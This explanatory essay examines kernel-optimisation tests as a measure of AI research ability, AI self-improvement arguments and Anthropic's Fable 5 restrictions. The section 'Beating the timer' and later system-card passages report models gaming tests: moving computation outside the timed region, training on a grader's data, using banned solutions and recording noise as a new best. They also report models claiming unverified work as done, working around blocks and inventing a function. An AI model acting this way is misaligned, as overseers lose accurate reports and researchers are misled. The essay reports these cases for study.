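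## Kernel tests as a measure of AI research ability

AI developers and outside evaluators want to know when models could take over AI research, because systems that build their own successors might advance faster than society can adapt. They test models on small samples of research work, since they can't give a model a year of a laboratory's work and wait for the outcome. Kernel writing is a common choice. METR used it in its February 2025 study because it was a concrete bottleneck in AI development and automating it could bring large speedups.

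Kernels are easy to score, but a kernel test covers little of what research involves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research, and research includes deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Whoever sets a kernel test has already chosen the problem, supplied the starting code and decided to judge the result by running time.

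### METR's 2025 study

METR's earlier benchmark, RE-Bench, measured whether agents could automate one day of machine learning engineering. The 2025 study had more than 200 kernel tasks, compared with RE-Bench's one, but no human participants.

Most of the tasks came from KernelBench. METR added 14 harder ones based on recent systems, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the video generator Hunyuan Video. Its agent, called KernelAgent like PyTorch's later system, ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, the agent started a new attempt from an existing kernel or the original code, taking speed into account when choosing between them. It made 300 attempts per task, or 40 with OpenAI's o1, which cost eight times as much.

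| Models and method | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|
| Models in the original KernelBench study | 1.05× |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in METR's agent | 1.81× |
| o3-mini in METR's agent | 1.81× |
| All four models in METR's agent | 2.01× |

Each figure uses the fastest kernel found for each task, and a task counts as 1× if no kernel beat the original code. METR attributes most of the rise from 1.05× to 1.81× to its agent and better prompts, so a low score on a cheap test can badly understate what a model can do. The original study spent less than $1 per task, while METR spent up to $35 with each agent, and the kernels were still getting faster after 200 to 300 attempts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions also closed almost all of its gap with o3-mini on the new tasks.

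On average, using o3-mini to optimise a program already paid for itself once the program had run for 27 hours on an H100. A human engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so METR expected the main benefit to go to small projects that could not have afforded an engineer.

METR did not conclude that models could replace kernel engineers. Its baseline was simple PyTorch code. It also estimated that a frontier laboratory spends about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agents had used. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention-2, and they could not adapt it to new constraints when METR asked them to. Thirteen months later, however, NVIDIA's AVO agent improved on FlashAttention-4.

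### Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. Several cards include a kernel task. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes it only as "a performance engineering kernel optimization challenge". Anthropic runs each test 30 times, reports the best kernel speedup, and estimates how long a person would need to reach certain speedups.

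The table combines those estimates with the models' best results. The last column shows how long the kernel would take if the starting code ran for one second.

| Version of the kernel | Speedup | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 1× | 1,000 ms |
| About 1 hour of human work | 4× | 250 ms |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 5.3 ms |
| About 8 hours of human work | 200× | 5.0 ms |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 4.0 ms |
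| About 40 hours of human work | 300× | 3.3 ms |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 2.5 ms |
| Claude Opus 5 | 449× | 2.2 ms |

The speedups are this large because the starting code is very slow. Anthropic estimates that a person could remove 99.5 percent of the running time in a working day. If the test had started from that person's version, Mythos Preview would have scored 2.0×, and Opus 5 would have scored 2.2× instead of 449×. Opus 5's result is still impressive, since its kernel is 1.5 times as fast as the one Anthropic would expect a person to write in a 40-hour week.

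Simple mistakes can make a program hundreds of times slower than it needs to be. For example, a program that runs on one of an H100's 132 SMs could become up to 132 times as fast by using all of them. Moving its multiplications from FP32 on the CUDA cores to bf16 on the tensor cores could multiply its speed by up to another 15. PyTorch's standard operations already avoid such mistakes, so METR's 1.81× and Anthropic's 399× are not comparable.

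The best of 30 attempts is also an unreliable measure of progress. Opus 4.6's best result was lower than Opus 4.5's, although Anthropic judged its performance across all the attempts to be substantially higher than that of earlier models. An experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's standard score, to 427×, which was a bigger difference than the next few generations of models made.

### Code that trains a small model

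A second test is closer to AI development as a whole. The model receives a program that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. The program runs only on an ordinary processor (CPU), so the test involves no GPU kernels, but it requires much the same work of rewriting, running and timing code. An expert's reference solution is 4 times as fast as the starting code, a speedup Anthropic equates to four to eight hours of human work.

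Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gave an average of 52×. Anthropic describes this as a change from "super helpful to superhuman" in under a year, within a clearly defined experiment. However, the human figure of 4× comes from less than a day's work, and a person with a week or more might also get far beyond it.

Anthropic later found a fault in the measurements. It had run the test on virtual machines with different processors, so a model's score depended partly on the hardware it happened to get. In June 2026, it repeated the test on one fixed type of processor, with about 30 trials per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes these results:

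| Model | Speedup on the fixed processor |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× |

The June card corrects Mythos Preview's score from the 52× in its own card to 42×, but either figure fits the trend of rapid improvement. Opus 4.8's average fell because it usually stopped after one further round of optimisation and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. The average therefore depends on how long a model keeps optimising as well as how skilled it is.

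By July, this test no longer separated the best models. Opus 5 scored 68.5×, almost the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore added a harder version to the Opus 5 card, in which the model starts from the already optimised reference code. Mythos 5 made that code 8.4 times as fast, and Opus 5 made it 14.2 times as fast. These smaller speedups better show what the models add to competent human work. Anthropic lists the same human equivalent for both versions, four to eight hours for a 4× speedup. That seems too low for the harder version, since a person would normally need longer to improve optimised code.

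### Beating the timer

Reward hacking affected these tests too. In the training-code test, Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that the program already called outside the timed section, so the timed section only looked up a finished answer. In a forecasting test from the same suite, it found the grader's scoring data and trained its model on them.

Anthropic had not seen either trick in these evaluations before. It excluded the affected trials, and people checked every run that produced a maximum score, so the published speedups should not include results from either trick. In two subtasks of the kernel test, Opus 4.6 had also used solutions that the instructions explicitly banned.

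### Why Anthropic stopped relying on the suite

Anthropic designed the tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability. A model that can't speed up a training program is unlikely to automate AI research, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much less informative, because research also requires abilities that the tests don't cover.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds, and in February 2026 Anthropic said most of the suite was saturated. The company planned to stop reporting the results, but later system cards still include some of them for comparison. Anthropic wrote that the next level of autonomy was harder to rule out for Opus 4.6 than for any previous model, partly because it took the 427× kernel as a sign that existing tools were limiting the model's performance.

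The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether three months of better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five people at first said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, found that each had either meant an easier or different threshold or grown more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of zero. Anthropic followed up only with those who had said yes, so the count could only fall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but warned that Anthropic's evaluation process was breaking down.

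### What later system cards use

Anthropic's current threshold concerns the pace of its research as a whole. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic says that doubling each person's output would not be enough, because additional research effort brings diminishing returns.

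The main evidence is now staff experience. For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 41 cases, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or verified when it was not, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping.

Two examples from the Mythos Preview card show failures that a kernel test can miss. In one, a user asked the model for a tutorial on transferring GPU optimisations to another accelerator. The model read the kernel's source code but never checked which method the company's production models used, so the tutorial's main argument was irrelevant. It also invented a function that did not exist. In the other, the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. Its notes gave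 a typical time of 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, although the 1.4 percent difference was noise. A benchmark that keeps the fastest time would have rewarded this behaviour, even though the result would have misled a researcher who relied on it.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had chosen an unproductive next step, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's choice better than the person's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, though it depends on Claude judging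 newer Claude models fairly.

In another experiment, AI agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

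Anthropic's broadest measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. If AI were speeding up AI development, each successive model should rise further above the old trend. Mythos Preview jumped above it, but Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount, and Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic took this as evidence against compounding acceleration. The index can detect a change only once new models exist, so it gives little advance warning.

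METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model still misread some subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's findings on the successor, Mythos 5.1, again agreed with Anthropic's own assessment.

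OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and likewise defines it by its effect on research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this could be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Writing fast kernels might help a model reach either level, but would not be enough to show that it had.

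### Fable 5's limits on model development

In June 2026, Anthropic began restricting other developers' use of its models for frontier language model development. Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, has the same weights with additional safeguards. One safeguard screens for requests related to this work, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips. Anthropic's examples do not include kernel writing, and the company wrote that the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected.

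At first, users could not tell when the restriction applied. When Fable 5 detected a dangerous request about biology or cybersecurity, it openly passed it to a weaker model. For frontier model development, it kept answering, but less effectively. On the day of the release, a user in the Hacker News *System Card* discussion quoted the original paragraph, including the statement that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". According to jc-aiwiki, a public wiki that summarised the card, Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

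AI researchers, developers and policy experts objected soon after the release (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*). By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed the system. Fable 5's apps now pass such requests to the latest Opus model and tell the user, while the API blocks them by default and gives a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new version.

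Anthropic argues that the restriction is needed because Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break that rule would gain the most. Anthropic also argues that the limits make Fable 5 less attractive for research at other laboratories, which reduces the risk that a misaligned model could sabotage that research. In 2025, METR withheld the code of its kernel-writing agent because of a related concern.

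The secrecy was much harder to defend than the restriction. A researcher who received a poor answer could not know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and might have abandoned a sound idea. An outside test of Fable 5 on training infrastructure could also have measured the safeguard instead of the model's ability. A visible block avoids both problems, although people breaking the rules can also see when to rephrase a request.

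Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. Critics also called the policy anti-competitive, because Anthropic was limiting rivals' use of Mythos 5 while its own staff used the model extensively in their research. The restriction probably matters most to developers without a comparable model. The largest rivals have strong models of their own, and a month later OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the company's production kernels.

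## Whether faster kernels speed up AI development as a whole

Every AI experiment and training run executes kernels, so faster kernels could speed up AI research in general. If the better models that result then write still faster kernels, the process might feed itself. The argument for such a loop has five premises:

1. AI models make AI software run faster.
2. The gain reaches the computing power used for research and training.
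3. More effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it) brings better models sooner.
4. Better models find further gains.
5. Those gains do not shrink too fast.

Measurements of whole training runs and serving systems support the first premise, but the gains are much smaller than those in tests. Mythos Preview first scored 52× on Anthropic's test of training code, but Anthropic cautions that this score "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

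### From serving to research

AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. OpenAI's 20 percent saving was in serving, so it helps research only if the company moves the freed chips to research. The effect could then be large. For example, if a company uses 60 percent of its chips for serving and 40 percent for research and training, needing 20 percent fewer chips to serve the same requests would free 12 percent of its fleet. Moving those chips to research and training would increase the computing power available for that work by 30 percent.

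The company could also use those chips to serve more customers or lower its prices, so whether research benefits is partly a business decision. Reinforcement learning is an exception, since faster inference shortens the training itself in that case.

### The utilisation ceiling

No kernel can push a chip beyond 100 percent of its peak speed. Raising utilisation from 40 to 80 percent doubles output, but the same chip can't then double its output again. If each round of improvement made a training run 10 percent faster than the round before, a run that started at 40 percent utilisation would reach the limit in the tenth round.

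The gains are likely to shrink well before that. If a first gain of 10 percent is followed by gains half as large each time, the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

however many rounds follow.

Other sources of progress are much larger. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes that computing power is tripling every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about ten each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Gains from faster kernels are mostly separate from it, since a faster kernel usually does the same arithmetic in less time.

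At those rates, effective compute grows about 30-fold a year without any change in utilisation. A one-off gain then brings later models forward by

time gained in years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The last column of the table uses the low end of Epoch AI's range, which gives 6-fold growth.

| One-off gain | Time gained at 30× a year | Time gained at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes 1% less time | 1 day | 2 days |
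| 10% more output | 10 days | 19 days |
| The shrinking series, 1.21× | 21 days | 39 days |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 80% | 74 days | 141 days |

Doubling utilisation would be worth as much as doubling the number of chips, so companies have good reason to pay for it. But it would bring future models forward by only a few months, and progress would then continue at its old rate.

Some training runs have more room for improvement. Beam's average utilisation was 18 percent, so perfect software could have made it 5.6 times as fast, equal to about six months of growth at 30-fold a year. But much of the unused capacity was lost to communication, memory traffic and waiting, which better compute kernels can only partly reduce. The most heavily tuned kernels have little room left to improve. AVO's attention kernel already reaches 74 percent of the B200's peak, so a later version that does the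 same arithmetic in the same number format can be at most 1.35 times as fast.

Better models find further gains, as the fourth premise requires. Matrix multiplication kernels written by successive GPT models went from 0.73 times the speed of Triton's to matching it. But even a more capable model can find only a small improvement in a nearly optimal kernel.

### What could keep the gains coming

Utilisation falls again when new hardware arrives. Together AI's Blackwell kernels reached only 42 to 44 percent of the roofline on Rubin before engineers retuned them. Much of the work on a new chip therefore restores efficiency that the old one already had, but restoring it sooner is valuable. Suppose a chip runs at 40 percent utilisation in its first year and 60 percent in the next two. If AI-written kernels brought it to 60 percent from the start, it would do 12.5 percent more computation over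 the three years.

Lower-precision formats raise the limit on how fast kernels can run, although switching from 16 to 8 bits made DeepSeek-V3's training only 22 percent faster. Today's 4-bit formats can be halved only twice more before they reach a single bit, and each halving makes accuracy harder to preserve.

Fast kernels may help most by letting researchers test unusual model designs. A new architecture starts without tuned kernels, so it can look slow next to a transformer even if it learns more from the same amount of arithmetic. The Mamba models in the *LLM4LLM* experiments ran 14 to 33 times as fast after an AI system replaced their eager PyTorch code. If a usable kernel takes a day instead of months, researchers can try many more designs at a realistic scale.

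A better architecture can bring far larger gains than a faster kernel. Epoch AI discusses an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less training compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach the same result at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Hardware utilisation does not limit such gains. Faster kernels might help researchers find better architectures, but the case for this is still mostly theoretical because studies of AI-written kernels measure running time, not whether such discoveries followed.

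Automation also frees kernel engineers for other research. How much that helps depends on whether a company is short of people or of chips.

### Chips that models help design

AI models can also raise the limits of the hardware by improving chip designs. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had improved circuit blocks of AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14 percent in power, performance and area (the silicon a circuit takes up), compared with a heavily optimised baseline. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. It also confirmed single-digit improvements to important parts of its next flagship CPU.

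The method resembles a kernel search. The model rewrites the code that describes a circuit, and software from the chip-design company Synopsys verifies that the new circuit behaves like the old one and estimates its power use, speed and size. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the three measures. It also does not say how much of the GPU the improved blocks occupy, so the whole chip could improve by much less than 14 percent.

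OpenAI has published more detail on Jalapeño, its own inference chip. The company began using o3-mini, a fairly weak model by current standards, on the design in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Overall, OpenAI's engineers estimate that changes the models proposed reduced the area of the logic cells by 13 percent in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit. The finished chips confirmed that the changes worked.

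Newer models are better at designing processors. OpenAI gave five of its models two small open-source processors and asked for designs that execute more instructions per second. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both, using about 112,000 tokens per attempt. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing code, perhaps partly because they could leave out features, such as performance counters, that did little for the test programs but that a commercial chip usually needs.

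Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. The AlphaEvolve team at Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that the silicon now includes one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs, which the lab's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls counterintuitive but efficient. The team doesn't say how much the design improves the chip.

The hardware loop is slower because a chip must be manufactured before anyone can use it. A company can deploy a kernel the day it passes its tests and replace it the next day if it fails, but a faulty circuit may require another round of manufacturing. Models began helping with Jalapeño in early 2025, and engineering samples were running real workloads by June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, OpenAI expected small deployments around late 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027. One cycle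 therefore takes about two years.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can shorten chip development. If circuit optimisation takes 12 months of a 36-month project and AI reduces it to five months, the project still takes 29 months. Physical layout, manufacturing and testing take as long as before unless AI speeds them up too. The new chip also needs new kernels when it arrives.

### Returns to software research

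Kernels are only one part of AI software. Kernel improvements can't raise a chip's utilisation above 100 percent, but architectures, training methods and data have no obvious comparable limit, so a feedback loop that covers all of them could go much further than one limited to kernels. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. More efficient software would let those chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

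The outcome depends on the returns to software research, *r*. If doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, then

- with *r* above 1, progress accelerates
- with *r* equal to 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace
- with *r* below 1, progress slows down

In this simple model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, about the current pace by Eth and Davidson's estimate.

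| Returns, *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

With *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, so some other limit would have to stop the growth. For kernels alone, *r* must eventually fall towards zero, because extra effort yields almost no improvement as utilisation approaches its maximum.

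Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, which puts *r* above 1. Their six-month doubling time lies between two imperfect figures for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, not counting improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running models of equal quality halved every 3.6 months, partly because hardware became cheaper.

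Epoch AI reports that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and thinks many of them contain two errors. One, which makes *r* too low, is the assumption that software efficiency grows threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, which means 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6 and would roughly double *r* if nothing else changed.

The other error is to credit researchers with progress that came from larger training runs, which makes *r* too high. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so companies gained efficiency just by training bigger models with an idea they already had. In the experiment that Epoch AI discusses, most of the measured gains came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. With a fixed supply of chips, this kind of progress would slow down. However, the experiment used at most 10¹⁸ operations,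 and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³.

Better data may avoid this problem, since AI systems could generate examples and training environments without larger training runs. Epoch AI's post still suggests that runaway acceleration is unlikely, but it estimates about a 15 percent chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

Davidson is more confident. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he gives about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version warns that the formal model may make guesses look like evidence. For example, half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies.

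Eth and Davidson identify two practical obstacles: a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, and training a new model can take months. Faster kernels ease both, but only up to the limit of how fully the chips can be used, and further gains would have to come from better algorithms.

### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

Research takes people, or AI systems that do their work, and chips to run experiments. Kwa combines the two with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

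research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this model, kernels that add 10 percent to research compute speed up research by 4.4 percent, and doubling compute speeds it up by 37 percent. Moving all kernel engineers to other research would speed it up less, by 1.7 percent if they make up 3 percent of the technical staff.

General help with coding has a much larger effect than faster kernels. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Kwa calculates that each researcher now produces √8, or 2.83, times as much research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes the company's research 1.77 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast as before, each researcher would have to produce 3.5 times as much.

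Extra lines of code can exaggerate the gain. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, Kwa's estimate of output per researcher falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times the old level. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a job-monitoring web page that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

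Greenblatt's formula lets research speed grow without limit as labour grows, even if compute stays fixed. Sceptics expect a harder limit, because ideas are of little use until someone tests them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expresses their objection with a different formula. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, it is

research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

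where a more negative ρ means that labour is a poorer substitute for compute. With ρ = −0.2 and fixed compute, 10 times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, 100 times as much makes it 6 times as fast, and no amount can make it more than 32 times as fast. With ρ = −1, the limit is only 2.

If this objection is right, kernels matter more. Near the limit, research speed is proportional to compute, so a 10 percent gain from kernels speeds up research by 10 percent. A company with plenty of AI researchers and too few chips would therefore gain the most from better kernels, until it reached the utilisation ceiling.

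In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

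Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they counted only experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. The price of such experiments has risen faster than wages because the models have grown. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers don't speed up progress without extra experiments. In that case, progress could accelerate indefinitely on a fixed supply of chips only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

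Under this second model, faster kernels might not allow any more experiments. If software becomes twice as fast and the company uses the gain to train a model with twice as much arithmetic, each near-frontier experiment also needs twice as much. The number of experiments then stays the same unless the company limits model size.

The data cannot show which model is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing the question directly. For example, Epoch AI suggests limiting researchers' compute to see how much their progress slows.

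### How much has AI sped up Anthropic's research?

The most direct evidence on AI development as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

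The finding goes beyond Anthropic's earlier reading of its index, in which Mythos 5 and Opus 5 seemed to show no compounding acceleration. METR also had scores for unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

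Faster kernels can account for only a small part of a 1.9-fold acceleration. If benchmark progress tracks research speed and Greenblatt's formula holds, kernels would have had to make Anthropic's research compute about 4.2 times as effective to produce the whole acceleration. Gains that large occur on neglected software, but they are far above the 1 percent at Google or the 20 percent at OpenAI. The exact contribution of kernels is unknown because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

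In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR credits too much of the acceleration to AI, a share he gives as 80 percent. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and this research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli estimates that counting it reduces AI's share to less than half. Faster kernels make the contributions of AI and compute harder to separate, because AI that writes them can increase the amount of research that the same chips support.

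Reasoning models are another possible cause of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. This explanation fits METR's result less well, however, because reasoning models were in use well before October 2025.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

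Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls because models never acquire good research judgement, or because the supply of chips, electricity or network bandwidth cannot keep up. If chips were the constraint, faster kernels would get more computation from existing chips but would not remove the need for new chip factories.

In the scenario Anthropic considers most likely, AI does most of the development work and efficiency gains compound, while people still choose research directions and judge results. The slowest human steps then set the organisation's pace, as in Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its staff also have many more ideas for projects than they can pursue.

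In the remaining scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace of progress would depend on how much compute they had and how quickly they found ways to train and run models more efficiently. Kernel writing would be one task in a fully automated process, and no engineer would need to choose which kernel to improve next.

Anthropic's measurements put the company in the middle scenario. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude worked with people or led in more than 90 percent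 of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area measured. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on the company's main internal platform.

Converting the 26 percent figure into a speedup requires assumptions. If that share of the work had once taken 26 percent of staff time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, people could finish the same projects 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with most of the other work would raise this estimate, and the time spent supervising Claude would lower it.
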